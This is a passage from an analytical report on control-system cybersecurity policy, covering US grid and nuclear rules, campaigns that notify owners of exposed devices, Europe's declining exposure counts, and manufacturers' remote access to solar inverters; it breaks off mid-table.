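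Owners may not know what they are protecting. Forescout's *Want to Improve Bulk Electric System Cybersecurity?* quotes an earlier version of the standard, which exempted them from keeping an inventory of low-impact systems. Some of the water utilities attacked in 2026 may have had undocumented modems, and a power company could have the same problem while complying with the rule.

FERC expects CIP-003-11 to cost a small owner about $34,000, including paperwork over the first three years. At that price, extending the same controls to 150,000 American water providers would cost about $5 billion. The actual cost would probably be lower, because a village waterworks has less to secure than a small power company, but the estimate helps explain why a grid-style rule for water would need thresholds too.

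### Network monitoring and cloud services

For the upper tiers, FERC has concentrated on detecting intruders who are already inside control networks. In January 2023 it ordered NERC to write a standard for monitoring traffic within those networks. FERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-015-1* (2025) approved the first version, and FERC approved an expanded one in August 2026. According to Dragos' *FERC Approves NERC CIP-015-2* (2026), monitoring becomes compulsory at control centres in October 2028, and the last phase, for other medium-impact sites, begins in October 2031, almost nine years after FERC's order.

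These requirements cover high-impact systems, and medium-impact systems only if they have routable connections to the outside. Low-impact sites are exempt, so an owner can still avoid a costly obligation by keeping its sites small enough to count as low-impact, or by using only serial connections to the outside for medium-impact systems. Dragos, which sells monitoring equipment, found adequate monitoring in only 46 percent of the industrial environments it assessed. Its customers are not a random sample of power companies, but the figure suggests that many owners do not monitor their networks unless a rule requires it.

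Cloud computing poses a different problem, because the standards assume owners can document and control the machines they use. According to Energy Central's *The power industry needs a new path to the cloud*, companies with high- or medium-impact sites have mostly been reluctant to put even sensitive information about their control systems in the cloud, though a handful of low-impact control centres already run in the cloud. In April 2026, Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* described a NERC proposal for a parallel set of standards, the "100-series", designed for cloud services and outside suppliers.

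This matters for AI agents because many of them run on a supplier's servers. At a high- or medium-impact site, such an agent would face the same compliance problem as any other cloud service. At a low-impact site, the obstacle is much smaller. If NERC adopts the parallel standards, owners of high- and medium-impact sites could accept cloud-based control more easily, even if they judge the danger to be the same as before.

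### Evidence that the standards worked

No public before-and-after measurement shows how the standards changed the number of remote connections to the grid. NERC's 2022 report says that the access controls for low-impact sites reduced "an enormous amount of risk", but gives no figures. In 2023 NERC required companies to report how many of their low-impact sites had outside connections. It removed the answers from the public version of its 2024 study because they could help someone plan an attack. Even the full data would describe only one year.

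Internet scans offer only hints about whether the standards reduce exposure. During Project SHINE, a survey of exposed devices that ended in 2014, analysts found a substation directly connected to the internet and could identify its individual circuit breakers. Weiss reports in *Utility assets continue to be cyber vulnerable and critical information publicly accessible* that the substation operated below 100 kilovolts and so did not need a cybersecurity assessment under the standards. The project also found dozens of exposed wind farms. These findings don't establish that the standards kept larger substations offline, because nobody has published exposure rates for sites inside and outside the rules, and larger substations may always have had private communication lines.

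Violation counts would not settle the matter either, because auditors work from documents, and a violation can mean an open connection or just a missing record. The count could also rise only because the rules expanded to cover millions more devices. Audits are better for identifying particular problems. For example, FERC's staff found a continuing risk from outside cloud services, according to RTO Insider.

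The remaining evidence is the judgment of people who knew the industry, and they disagreed early on about the standards. Weiss (2009), in *Have the NERC CIPs made the grid more secure*, quotes Dale Peterson of Digital Bond as writing that the standards had "significantly reduced risk" and that no honest observer could deny it. By November 2010 Assante had left NERC and was more critical. He told the Senate that many of the 43 requirements should already have been common practice but were not, which implies that the standards forced some improvement. But he thought companies had come to treat them as a checklist, so the minimum became a "glass ceiling" (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Cyber Security--2010*, 2011).

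Both were probably right, but about different companies. A utility that had done nothing would improve under the rules, while one with an ambitious security team might do only what the auditor checked. The effect on equipment outside the rules may have been worse. Control Global's *The NERC CIPs continue to expose the grid to significant cyber vulnerabilities* (2016) argues that the exclusions led many utilities to deliberately ignore security for assets the standards did not cover. These utilities may have treated an exemption as evidence that the equipment was safe.

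### The pipeline directives

American pipelines got binding rules much faster, after a crisis. In May 2021 Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the East Coast's fuel, shut down for several days after ransomware infected its office computers. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees pipeline security, issued its first directive that month and a second in July. Both directives applied to operators that TSA had designated as critical, so pipelines also have a threshold, though the agency decides which operators meet it.

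Operators complained that the second directive was too prescriptive, and in 2022 TSA rewrote it to specify required results. One is that the pipeline can keep operating safely if an intruder takes over the office network. Like the grid standards, the directive allows a connection between the office and control networks but requires the owner to control it. TSA had to keep renewing the temporary directives, and in November 2024 it proposed a permanent rule to replace them.

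## US nuclear plants: isolation required by licence

The grid standards and pipeline directives allow outside connections as long as owners protect them. The rules for American nuclear plants are stricter, and these plants are the best candidate for a sector that kept its most important controls off outside networks. By 2003, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, required isolation or one-way communication for safety systems. A 2009 rule extended protection to many more computers. Isolation seems to have lasted at the existing plants, but under conditions that few other sectors share and that some new reactor designs would remove.

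### The worm at Davis-Besse

On 25 January 2003 the Slammer worm, a program that copied itself across the internet, got into the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The company's firewall would have blocked it, but a consultant who supplied software had a private line that joined the corporate network behind the firewall. The worm infected the consultant's server, then spread over that line to the corporate network and from there to the plant network, according to an NRC information notice (2003).

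The extra traffic stopped the plant's computers from communicating. Operators lost the safety parameter display, which shows the most important readings in one place, for 4 hours 50 minutes, and the plant's process computer for 6 hours 9 minutes. CBS News reported that operators use both systems to follow pressure and temperature during accidents, but the NRC did not formally class them as safety equipment.

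The worm never affected the functions that control the reactor and shut it down, and the display had an analogue backup that kept working. The reactor also happened to have no fuel in it. It had been offline since February 2002, when workers found a hole in the reactor head (OODA Loop, 2003). Representative Edward Markey wrote to the NRC's chairman that future worms would not attack only defueled plants (Markey, 2003).

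The connection stayed in place because of poor communication inside the company. The NRC had warned owners in February 2002 about links that bypass network protection, but the company's IT staff dealt with the warning without telling the engineers who ran the plant's computers. Those engineers also didn't know about a software fix that Microsoft had released six months before the worm arrived. Afterwards the owner began documenting every outside connection and put a firewall between the plant and corporate networks, but kept the two connected. The owner had not violated any NRC requirement, and Markey asked whether the requirements were therefore inadequate.

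At Davis-Besse, NRC regulations required safety-related systems to be isolated or to have "send-only communication" (NRC, quoted by OODA Loop, 2003), and the worm did not affect those systems. The requirement did not cover the monitoring computers, which the owner had linked to the office network much as a factory would. This contrast within one plant suggests that the requirement mattered more than any special caution among nuclear engineers. The age of the equipment may explain part of the difference, since analogue safety systems have no network port.

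### The 2009 rule and its defensive levels

The industry published its own cybersecurity programme in 2005, according to a timeline from Sandia National Laboratories (2026), and the NRC issued a binding rule in March 2009. The rule, 10 CFR 73.54 (*Protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*, eCFR), covers digital systems that serve safety, security or emergency preparedness, along with any support equipment whose compromise would harm those functions. Owners had until 23 November 2009 to submit a plan and timetable for NRC approval. The rule sets the result that owners must achieve but leaves the method to their plans, and it does not mention air gaps or one-way devices.

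The NRC's *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Facilities* (2010), Regulatory Guide 5.71, describes one acceptable method, which sorts a plant's networks into five levels, from the outside world at level 0 to safety and security systems at level 4. Data may flow down from level 4 to level 3 and from level 3 to level 2, but not back up. An engineer in the site office can therefore see the temperature of the reactor's cooling water but cannot send a command to the pump that circulates it.

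A firewall can enforce such a policy, but it filters messages in software, so a wrong setting can let commands through. A one-way data device, like the laser gateways Waterfall sells, enforces the policy physically because the office side has no transmitter.

Most network software waits for a reply confirming that each batch of data arrived, which a one-way link can't carry. A computer on the plant side therefore collects the readings, supplies the replies and sends a copy across the link, often with extra data so that the receiver can repair errors. A second computer rebuilds the readings into a database for the office. The plant gets no confirmation that the copy arrived. A bad setting may lose data but can't open a path for commands. The device can't block traffic on a second cable that bypasses it, which is how the worm got past the firewall at Davis-Besse.

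A plant with one of these devices is not strictly air-gapped, because data still leaves, but outside software has no write access.

### Twelve years to full compliance

The NRC checked compliance in three phases, according to its *Inspection Procedure 71130 Attachment 10 Cybersecurity* (2026). Inspectors first verified that owners had identified their critical systems, separated the network levels and controlled portable devices. They then checked that owners had fixed the problems found in the first round. Finally, they inspected the complete programmes from 2017 to 2021. The last inspections finished 12 years after the NRC issued the rule, which is slow given that there are only a few dozen plants and the NRC can shut them down.

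Routine inspections began in 2022. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Cybersecurity Inspection Program* (2026) counts 339 deficiencies between January 2022 and September 2025, more than in any other area of nuclear security. The auditors examined 109 requests for information that inspectors sent before visits, which implies about three deficiencies per inspection. The deficiencies involved 73 of the 147 controls that owners must implement. Some of these controls concern management rather than technology, so a deficiency is not necessarily a way into the network. Owners blamed vague guidance and inspectors who interpreted it differently, and the auditors largely agreed.

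The audit states that critical systems "are isolated from external networks, including the internet". This is the best evidence that isolation held, but it is a description by the regulator's own auditor, not a test result. An inspection team spends one week on site and samples three critical systems. The NRC has 24 qualified inspectors, eight of whom have less than a year's experience.

The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposed rule, states that no owner has ever filed a report under the special procedure for cyber events. Owners have instead used older channels for reporting safety and security problems, so the lack of reports under this procedure does not mean that no cyber events occurred.

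The cost of isolation is harder to establish. The NRC expects its proposal to relax rules on guards, drug testing and cybersecurity to save the industry and the agency about $45 million a year, or roughly $800,000 per plant. The cybersecurity part is probably much smaller, and it covers only what owners would save from looser rules, not what they spend on isolation. The industry considered the burden worth contesting. In 2014 its trade body, the Nuclear Energy Institute, asked the NRC to narrow the range of systems the rule covers, and the NRC (2021) refused seven years later.

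The 55 plants are closer to one case than to 55 when calculating a base rate, because they all follow the same rule and 54 of them wrote their plans from the same industry template.

### Laptops, memory sticks and spare parts

Isolated controllers still need new software, which someone has to carry in. Under the NRC's inspection procedure, which treats portable media and mobile devices as a route for attack, inspectors check who may use them and how. The procedure also covers maintenance tools, because connecting one can cause unintended changes to a controller. Owners can scan media at a dedicated station before using it on a critical system.

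Replacement parts are another route into isolated systems, since many are ordinary commercial products. Inspectors therefore look at how the supplier developed the part, who tested it and where the owner stored it before installation.

Eric Byres objected that files would get past air gaps on laptops and USB sticks anyway, and this does happen at nuclear plants. But these routes give much less access than a live connection. A technician has to be on site, the owner can record each visit, and nobody can use a USB stick to adjust a valve remotely every few minutes.

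### Why isolation held

Nuclear plants differ from other infrastructure in several ways that could explain the result.

| Condition | Nuclear plants | Water utilities | Power grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few sites | 55 plants | About 150,000 providers | About 1,673 organisations, some with dozens of sites |
| One licensing body | The NRC approves plans and inspects | States inspect, and EPA withdrew its cybersecurity memorandum | FERC and NERC audit and fine owners |
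| Severe consequences | Release of radiation | So far, mostly low pressure, flooding and manual work | Large blackouts, though one small site matters little |
| Owners who can bear the cost | No owner counts as a small business | Four in five community systems serve 3,300 people or fewer | Varies widely |
| Operators always on site | Yes | Often not | At large power stations, but seldom at wind and solar farms |

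The small number of sites makes inspection possible. The NRC plans 19 cybersecurity inspections a year, enough to visit every plant about once every three years. At that rate, visiting every American water provider would take nearly 8,000 years. But having few sites does not guarantee isolation. The pipeline directives also apply to a limited list of operators, yet they allow a link to the office network.

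The content of a rule seems to matter as much as the regulator's power to enforce it. Power companies face large fines for breaking the standards, but many of their generation sites give outside companies electronic access because the standards permit it.

The record on armed attack suggests that the threat of severe consequences does not make owners careful without a rule. Before 2001 the NRC staged mock assaults at 57 plants, and the defenders failed to prevent a simulated meltdown at 27 of them, even though owners had strengthened their security beforehand. Lyman (2026) writes in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it’s September 10, 2001* that the industry then pressed the NRC to end the tests. Owners resisted the expense even though the danger of a meltdown gave the regulator a reason to be strict. Lyman works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a long-standing critic of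 the industry, but the failure rate is hard to dismiss.

Cost recovery is a weaker explanation than it first appears. Some plants belong to regulated utilities that can ask state officials to add security costs to customers' bills, but others sell power at market prices and cannot. According to the NRC, all operating plants have fully implemented their plans, so both groups covered the cost. A large owner can spread that cost over a lot of electricity, while a village waterworks may have only a few hundred customers to charge.

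The constant presence of operators gets less attention but may matter most. Owners connect remote pumps to a network largely to save trips, but a nuclear plant must have licensed operators in its control room day and night, so a remote start button would save almost nothing. Nuclear owners benefit from sending data to distant engineers, but they can do that through a one-way device. They therefore gave up few of the benefits of remote control by isolating their plants.

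Only one sector in the table meets all five conditions, so the comparison can't show which are necessary. It does show that several of them don't produce isolation without the others.

### Pressure on existing plants

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC, in Executive Order 14300, to reduce "unnecessary burdens" in its security rules and its oversight of reactors. Cybersecurity inspections have since gone from every two years to every three, with one contractor on the team instead of two. In February 2026 NRC staff also recommended cutting the hours of direct security inspection by about half, according to Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (2026).

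The rule the NRC proposed in June 2026 would go further. Owners would have to provide "reasonable assurance" of protection instead of "high assurance", though the commission has treated the two phrases as equivalent since 2016. The NRC would also drop about 19 percent of the controls in Regulatory Guide 5.71, or around 28 controls if the cut applies to all 147. This would probably have little immediate effect on most plants, because only one plant based its plan on that guide. The proposal was still pending in late October, when the NRC finalised a separate rule on licensing new reactor designs, its first major reactor rule under the order (Hale, 2026, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd*).

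None of this requires an existing plant to remove a one-way device, and an owner would gain little by doing so while operators remain on site. Fewer inspections make it more likely that a forgotten link like the one at Davis-Besse will last for years.

### Reactors without a crew

Some developers of new microreactors, which would produce a tiny fraction of a conventional reactor's power, hope to reduce staff costs by running several from one distant control room or letting them run largely by themselves. If a round-the-clock crew costs $3 million a year and the reactor runs 90 percent of the time, the crew adds about $0.40 per megawatt-hour at a 1,000-megawatt reactor but about $76 at a 5-megawatt one. At that cost, whether a microreactor gets built could depend on remote operation. A one-way device would make remote operation impossible, because the distant operator has to be able to send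 commands.

The NRC's newer rules are less restrictive of such designs. A cybersecurity rule, 10 CFR 73.110, applies to reactors licensed under a framework the NRC completed in March 2026. It requires protection proportionate to the harm a cyberattack could cause. The June proposal would let new applicants under the older licensing routes choose this rule too. A reactor too small to release much radiation could then qualify for lighter protection, much as a small power station does under the grid standards. This approach is reasonable for a single reactor, but it could repeat the grid's problem of one supplier having write access to many small sites.

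NRC staff are also preparing to oversee artificial intelligence, cloud computing and autonomous operation, which all appear in a 2026 NRC slide presentation on cybersecurity inspections. At an existing plant, software in a supplier's cloud could analyse exported readings but could not act on them. An AI agent on a computer inside the protected network would need no outside link, so isolation alone would not keep it from the controls. But the 2009 rule would require the owner to evaluate any change to a protected system before making it.

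## Notifying owners, and the decline in Europe

American nuclear plants isolated their controllers because their licences required it. Exposure has also fallen in places with no such rule, sometimes by more than half within months. In the best-documented cases, someone traced the owner of a particular device and told them it was exposed. Europe's count of exposed hosts has fallen by about 9 percent since 2024, but the cause is much less clear. The most obvious possible cause is the EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, but it fits the pattern in only some countries.

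### An experiment with emails

A notification tells one owner about one device, while a public advisory leaves owners to work out whether it applies to them. *You've Got Vulnerability* (Li, Durumeric and colleagues, 2016) tested whether notifications work in a randomised experiment on about 45,800 exposed industrial hosts. Every block of internet addresses has a public registration record, which usually gives an email address for reporting abuse. The team found 2,563 of these contacts, covering about 80 percent of the hosts.

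The researchers left 657 contacts alone as a control group and emailed 1,239 directly. For the rest, they asked a government computer emergency team, either the one in the country concerned or the American one, US-CERT, to pass on the warnings. They then scanned the hosts every day. A contact counted as having acted if at least one of its hosts stopped responding and stayed that way.

After two weeks, about 18 percent of the contacts who got a detailed email had acted, three times the rate in the control group. Sending the details to US-CERT worked no better than sending nothing, and one national team said US-CERT had never forwarded anything to it.

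Some hosts would have vanished from the scans anyway, so without the control group the emails would have seemed about 6 percentage points more effective than they were. The measure was also lenient, since a contact with 50 exposed controllers counted as soon as it fixed one, and many fixed only some.

Most of the effect came within days. A month later the team wrote again to half of the contacts who had received the detailed email and done nothing, and the second message made no difference. Some of these people were probably the wrong contacts, but reaching the right person was not always enough. Some emails linked to a page of advice, and at most 40 percent of the contacts who visited it went on to fix anything. That figure includes other security problems the team tested alongside industrial equipment.

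### Telephone calls in Japan

Sasaki, Fujita and colleagues (2022), in *Exposed Infrastructures*, tried notifying owners by telephone. They looked for remote-management devices, which sit between a control system and the internet and let the operator of a dam, building or solar plant work from a web page. Ordinary industrial scans miss most of these devices because the devices don't use industrial protocols on the internet side. The team found 890 in Japan, at least 61 percent of them insecure, and excluded 359 at homes and other minor sites.

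To trace the owners of the rest, they used the facility names, photographs and maps on the devices' web pages. They then rang each organisation's main number and asked for the person in charge of the device.

| Stage | Devices remaining |
|---|---|
| Selected for notification | 531 |
| Owner identified | 352 |
| Owner telephoned | 317 |
| Person in charge reached | 212 |

For 56 of the devices, nobody the callers spoke to knew about them. The callers may have contacted the wrong organisations, or the owners' staff may have forgotten the devices, as some American utilities seem to have forgotten their modems.

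In follow-up scans, the number of detectable devices fell by 58 percent where the callers had reached the person in charge, 23 percent where they had reached only the main number, and 13 percent where they had not called. The team did not assign these groups at random. The devices they did not call about were at minor sites or had no identifiable owner, and an organisation that knows who looks after its equipment is probably more likely to fix it anyway. The calls probably caused less than the full 45-point difference between the first and last groups.

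The 58 percent also overstates how many devices strangers could no longer reach. The team had advised owners to remove the facility's name from the web page to attract less attention, but the follow-up scans tracked devices partly by those names, so a device without its name could drop out of the count while still online. Owners reported removing the name from 46 of the 212 devices and restricting network access for only 26, with plans to do so for another 26.

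Dodson and colleagues had to infer owners' motives from prices and behaviour, but the Japanese owners stated theirs. They said they were unable to restrict access to 52 devices, for 34 because operations depended on the current setup and for only 10 because of budget. Owners of another 22 devices decided against restricting access, and said of 19 that leaving things as they were had caused no actual damage. This is what the owner's decision rule predicts when the saving is visible and the harm has not yet happened.

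The campaign needed a team of four, two of them full-time, and one operator required 21 calls. Few governments could do this for every exposed device in a large country.

### Three hundred water screens

The most successful campaign involved American water utilities. *Turning Off the (Information) Flow* (Censys, 2025) describes nearly 400 operator interfaces that Censys found in October 2024, all running software from the same maker. Of these, 95 required a login, 264 let anyone watch the process and 40 let anyone control it.

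Censys doubted that utilities would welcome a message from a stranger, so it contacted the manufacturer and EPA instead. The manufacturer's first reply was polite but noncommittal. EPA gave priority to the 304 interfaces without a login and worked through its regional offices. The manufacturer began helping its customers after EPA contacted it. Owners had secured 24 percent of the systems after nine days and 58 percent by mid-November. In May 2025 fewer than 20 were still open.

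| Campaign | Who contacted the owner | Result | Without contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide, 2016 | Researchers, by email | 18% of contacts fixed at least one host in two weeks | About 6% |
| Japan, 2020–21 | Researchers, by telephone to the person in charge | 58% fewer detectable devices | 13% fewer |
| US water, 2024–25 | EPA and the manufacturer | 58% of open interfaces secured in about five weeks, and about 94% in seven months | Not measured |

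The three results measure different things, and the water campaign had no control group. Still, a fall of 94 percent in seven months is far too large to be ordinary turnover, because most of the exposed controllers Dodson and colleagues tracked stayed online for years. The campaign had unusually favourable conditions, since each page named the owner and place, a federal agency made the contact, and one supplier knew how to fix every system.

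EPA has since used a similar notification chain for individual cases. In June 2025 it found four exposed controllers at Colorado water systems and told the state regulator, which immediately contacted the utilities, according to Aqua Talk's *Coordination with Public Water Systems on SCADA Vulnerabilities* (2025).

Owners could secure an interface and still keep remote control. The manufacturer helped utilities add a second login check, which would make little sense if nobody was going to log in remotely. The Japanese owners mostly kept the remote access that their work depended on. The responses to notification are therefore good evidence that owners will close a connection to strangers when the right person asks, but not that they will stop operating equipment remotely.

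### When the address belongs to a telephone company

A researcher who finds an exposed pump on a mobile network can usually notify only the carrier, which has no authority over the controller's settings. Censys points out that the utility may never hear about it. In Li and colleagues' experiment, five of the contacts who got the detailed email had exposed devices that used DNP3, a protocol common on the power grid. All five were internet providers, and none had fixed a device after ten days.

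About 70 percent of exposed hosts are on mobile and consumer networks. If researchers could reach only the owners of the other 30 percent, and 58 percent of those devices went offline, total exposure would fall by about 17 percent.

Some devices on mobile networks do identify their owners. Many of the Japanese devices had mobile connections, and the team still traced two-thirds of the owners it looked for, because the devices' web pages named the site. A bare PLC may return only a model number. Sasaki and colleagues advised owners to take the name off the page, but this also makes it harder to warn them later.

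Internet providers at least know who their customers are. Umbelino argues that they should look for industrial protocols on their networks and alert the customers concerned. In *Tell Me You Fixed It*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) studied a stronger measure, quarantine, in which the provider isolates a vulnerable system until its owner fixes it. Quarantine would certainly get a utility's attention, but it could also cut off the one operator who monitors the pump from home.

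### Europe's falling count

Censys publishes Europe's share of exposed hosts, which has to be multiplied by the world total to give a count.

| Area | 2024 | Early 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 129,000 | 134,000 | +4% |
| Europe | 47,100 (36.5%) | 42,900 (32%) | −9% |
| Everywhere else | 81,900 | 91,100 | +11% |

The fall in share makes Europe's improvement look bigger than it was. If Europe had stayed at 47,100 hosts while the rest of the world grew, its share would still have dropped to about 34 percent. Growth elsewhere explains slightly more than half of the decline, and the removal of about 4,200 European hosts explains the rest.

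Those 4,200 do not seem to result from Censys excluding hosts that were probably not real devices. Cybersecurity Dive reported earlier figures of 36 percent of 129,000 and 31 percent of 138,000, which imply a similar fall of about 8 percent.

France, Italy and Belgium account for about 85 percent of Europe's decline in share, or 3.8 of the 4.5 percentage points. The rest of the continent lost 0.7 points, which could have happened without losing any hosts because the world total grew. These figures imply that the number of hosts in the rest of Europe changed by fewer than 1,000, whatever the three countries' starting shares were. Nearly all of the net fall in hosts was therefore in those three countries, and any explanation that applies equally to the whole EU has to account for that.

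### Belgium's warnings

Bitsight's scans showed a 42 percent fall in exposed Modbus addresses in Belgium from the first half of 2025 to the second. Exposure of KNX, a protocol for lighting and climate control, fell by 50 percent and that of Niagara Fox by 16 percent, while that of BACnet rose by 80 percent. Umbelino finds these changes consistent with targeted action on the declining protocols and a real expansion of building automation.

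The first half of that reading is plausible, but the second fits the data less well, because KNX, Niagara Fox and BACnet are all building protocols and a general expansion of building automation should have raised all three. Contractors may have been replacing one kind of system with another, or Bitsight's scanner may have got better at recognising BACnet. Umbelino warns that decoys and changes in scanning can also change the figure for a single protocol. The drop in Modbus is better evidence that owners disconnected industrial equipment, though the same problems could affect it.

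Belgium's national cybersecurity centre notifies owners as the Japanese researchers did, but on a much larger scale. It sends "spear warnings", which are individual alerts to organisations with a vulnerable system, an infection or stolen passwords. It developed them partly in response to NotPetya, destructive software that spread through company networks in 2017. The centre has the authority to identify the organisation behind an IP address, according to its own history (Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium, 2025). A private researcher usually can't do that when the address belongs to a carrier.

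The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium sent 32,005 spear warnings in 2025, up 42 percent from the year before (*More attacks, more reporting*, 2026). The total covers every kind of computer problem, so it does not show how many warnings went to owners of pumps or boilers. Warnings are still a good candidate explanation for the fall in Modbus in Belgium, because they increased in the same year and the Japanese and American campaigns show that direct contact can work.

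### Testing the NIS2 explanation

NIS2 requires organisations in sectors such as energy, water and transport to manage their cyber risks and report serious incidents. It does not specifically order them to take controllers off the internet. NIS2 is a directive, so it takes effect through national laws, which were due by 17 October 2024. Censys suggests that NIS2 may be one factor in the decline in Europe but says its data do not establish causation.

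Many governments missed the deadline, which allows a rough test. If the new laws caused the decline, exposure should have fallen mainly in the countries that had passed them.

| Country | National NIS2 law | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | In force October 2024 | Large part of Europe's decline |
| Italy | In force October 2024 | Large part of Europe's decline |
| Lithuania | In force October 2024 | IEC 104, a power-grid protocol, up 107% in 2025 |
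| France | Still a bill at the end of 2025 | Large part of Europe's decline |
| Netherlands | Still a bill at the end of 2025 | Modbus up 56% in 2025 |
| Portugal | Adopted December 2025 | Modbus up 86% and BACnet up 59% in 2025 |

Belgium, Italy, the Netherlands and Portugal fit the explanation. Lithuania doesn't, although its jump was in one protocol, which is weak evidence about a whole country. France is a bigger problem for the explanation because its exposure fell without a national law in force. French companies may have prepared early, but companies in the Netherlands and Portugal had the same reason to do so.

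The directive's deadlines make a direct effect even less likely. Belgium's most important organisations, which the directive calls essential entities, had until 18 April 2026 to put measures in place, according to the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium. Italian organisations had until October 2026 to put the basic measures in place. Both dates fall after Censys's count in early 2026. Censys also compares only two periods, so its figures can't show whether the Italian and French declines began before or after October 2024.

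NIS2 also doesn't cover many of the owners. *Discoverability of Industrial Systems in the Netherlands* (Ortega Gelabert, Rezgui and Moonen, 2021) found more than 1,000 exposed devices, mostly building controls. Where a device's name revealed its owner, the owner was usually a school or a sports club. The directive excludes most small organisations, so a sports club that puts its heating online will seldom have any duty under it.

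The law could still have reduced exposure indirectly in Belgium, by making owners easier to find months before any deadline for security measures. Organisations covered by NIS2 must register with the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium, and 2,410 had done so by March 2025. The centre says it can quickly alert an organisation when it sees a vulnerable system on a registered address, and that it gives NIS2 organisations priority.

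One explanation unrelated to regulation is that a few large carriers moved customers onto shared addresses that outsiders cannot contact. That would hide thousands of devices without their owners doing anything, and it would explain why so much of the decline is in three countries. Counts for each carrier would help test this explanation, because if it is right, the drop should be sudden and confined to a few networks.

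Attacks can also prompt owners to disconnect their devices. Forescout (2024) counted over 1,800 exposed Unitronics controllers worldwide in November 2023, the month of the attack at Aliquippa, and 937 in early February 2024. In Israel the decline began in early 2022, around the time of the earliest reported attacks there, but in the United States it began only at the end of 2023. Owners seem to respond much more to attacks in their own country than to attacks elsewhere. Pro-Russian groups often targeted Belgium in 2025, but mainly by flooding websites with traffic, which gives pump owners less reason to worry.

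On this evidence, the duties in NIS2 were probably not the main cause of the decline in Europe. Direct warnings, with some help from NIS2 registration, best explain the decline in Belgium. The declines in France and Italy remain unexplained.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

Warnings and NIS2 depend on owners acting. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act puts duties on manufacturers instead, and because it is a regulation, it applies in every member state without the need for national laws. It covers most products that contain software and can connect to a network, including PLCs, modems and operator interfaces.

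Since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning due within 24 hours. The main requirements start on 11 December 2027. New products will then have to have secure default settings, protect against unauthorised access and expose as few interfaces as possible. Manufacturers will also have to supply security updates, normally for at least five years. A manufacturer and a business customer can agree on different default settings for a tailor-made product.

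Secure defaults should reduce exposure through features that owners didn't know were switched on. The effect will be slow because products sold before the deadline are exempt from the main requirements unless someone substantially modifies them. Umbelino puts the working life of industrial hardware at 20 to 30 years. If owners replace equipment evenly over 25 years, only about a fifth of installed controllers will be subject to the new rules by the end of 2032.

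The act does not stop an owner from connecting a controller on purpose. A pump with a proper login and regular updates is safer to run from home, so some owners who had avoided connecting because of the risk may decide to do so.

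## Solar inverters: equipment sold with remote control built in

A rooftop solar system usually comes with a network connection, so the buyer doesn't have to decide to add one, as someone did with the modem on the town's pump. The inverter, the box that connects the panels to the grid, has a link to its manufacturer's cloud service, and the manufacturer can often send commands over that link. One rooftop hardly matters to the grid, but the largest manufacturers may each be able to reach more generating capacity than the European grid keeps in reserve. By late 2026 the EU, the United States and Lithuania had all restricted foreign inverters, but only Lithuania's law took away access that suppliers already had.

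### From the roof to the manufacturer's cloud

An inverter converts the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current used by the grid, which in Europe runs at 50 hertz (cycles per second). It also monitors the grid and must disconnect if the frequency leaves the range of 47.5 to 51.5 hertz or if the voltage stays too far from normal. It can change its output and help steady the local voltage. All of this depends on software settings that someone can change on site or remotely, so the inverter is both a controller and an actuator.

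*Solutions for PV Cyber Risks to Grid Stability* (2025), a study by the consultancy DNV for the trade association SolarPower Europe, describes how home inverters are usually connected. The inverter uses the home's router or its own SIM card to upload readings to the manufacturer's cloud. The homeowner sees the readings in a phone app, and the installer can diagnose faults remotely. Other companies, such as smart-home services, generally connect to the cloud and not directly to the inverter, so the manufacturer decides what each can do.

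Commands come back by the same route and can start or stop the inverter, change its output or grid settings, or replace its software. DNV assumed that anyone with remote access could do all of these things, because its testers often found weak access controls. Many brands limit what outside companies can do, but no regulation required this when DNV published the study in April 2025.

| Party | Homes and small businesses (under 1 megawatt) | Large solar farms |
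|---|---|---|
| Inverter manufacturer | Has access | Usually has no direct access after installation |
| Owner | Usually has only the functions in the app | Has access |
| Installer | Generally has access to the systems it installed | Has no access after installation |
| Aggregator, which runs many small systems as a group | Has access | Has access |

The manufacturer of a typical rooftop solar inverter has more control over it than the owner does. At a large solar farm, the manufacturer's access to the equipment goes through the operator's own control system.

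DNV assumed that 70 percent of small systems were online but thought the true share was above 90 percent, partly because some manufacturers limit the warranty on inverters that stay offline. Nobody has measured the share. According to NERC's 2019 figure, third parties had access to more than half of North American generation sites, but that included read-only access.

The owner's decision rule helps explain why so few people object. The owner of a pumping station has to pay for a connection, whereas a homeowner has to give something up to avoid one. If someone switched off a 5-kilowatt system for a day, the homeowner would lose a few euros' worth of electricity. Switching off 600,000 such systems at full output would remove 3 gigawatts from the grid, and other people would bear nearly all of the resulting loss.

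### One decision for a whole fleet

An inverter manufacturer's design choice affects all its customers, much as a contractor's standard modem setup affects the water utilities it serves. The manufacturer can later change that choice with a software update, which could also add functions that nobody considered at the time of purchase, including AI features.

If a forecaster counts a million connected inverters from one company, that is a million devices with remote write access, but they may reflect only one decision to grant it. They are good evidence that people will accept remote control when it comes with something they want, but much weaker evidence that the same people would agree to it if an installer asked them separately.

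Some companies can reach inverters from many manufacturers. Solarman, a cloud service for managing solar systems, has access to inverters totaling about 200 gigawatts, according to SolarPower Europe. Researchers at the security company Bitdefender found flaws in the service that would have let an intruder take over any account.

A supplier can also withdraw access from a whole fleet at once. The turbine maker Nordex immediately cut all its communications with wind farms after attackers got into its office systems in March 2022. Deutsche Windtechnik, a maintenance company, did the same after an attack in April 2022. The wind farms kept running because other companies operated them. By contrast, the number of exposed Rockwell controllers worldwide, whose owners had to act one by one, took more than six years to fall by nearly half.

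### Gigawatts within reach

DNV used shipment data to estimate how much capacity each manufacturer could control in Europe. The table applies DNV's 70 percent assumption to the six largest suppliers.

| Manufacturer | Shipped to Europe, 2015–2023 | Within remote reach at 70 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 114 GW | 80 GW |
| Sungrow | 54 GW | 38 GW |
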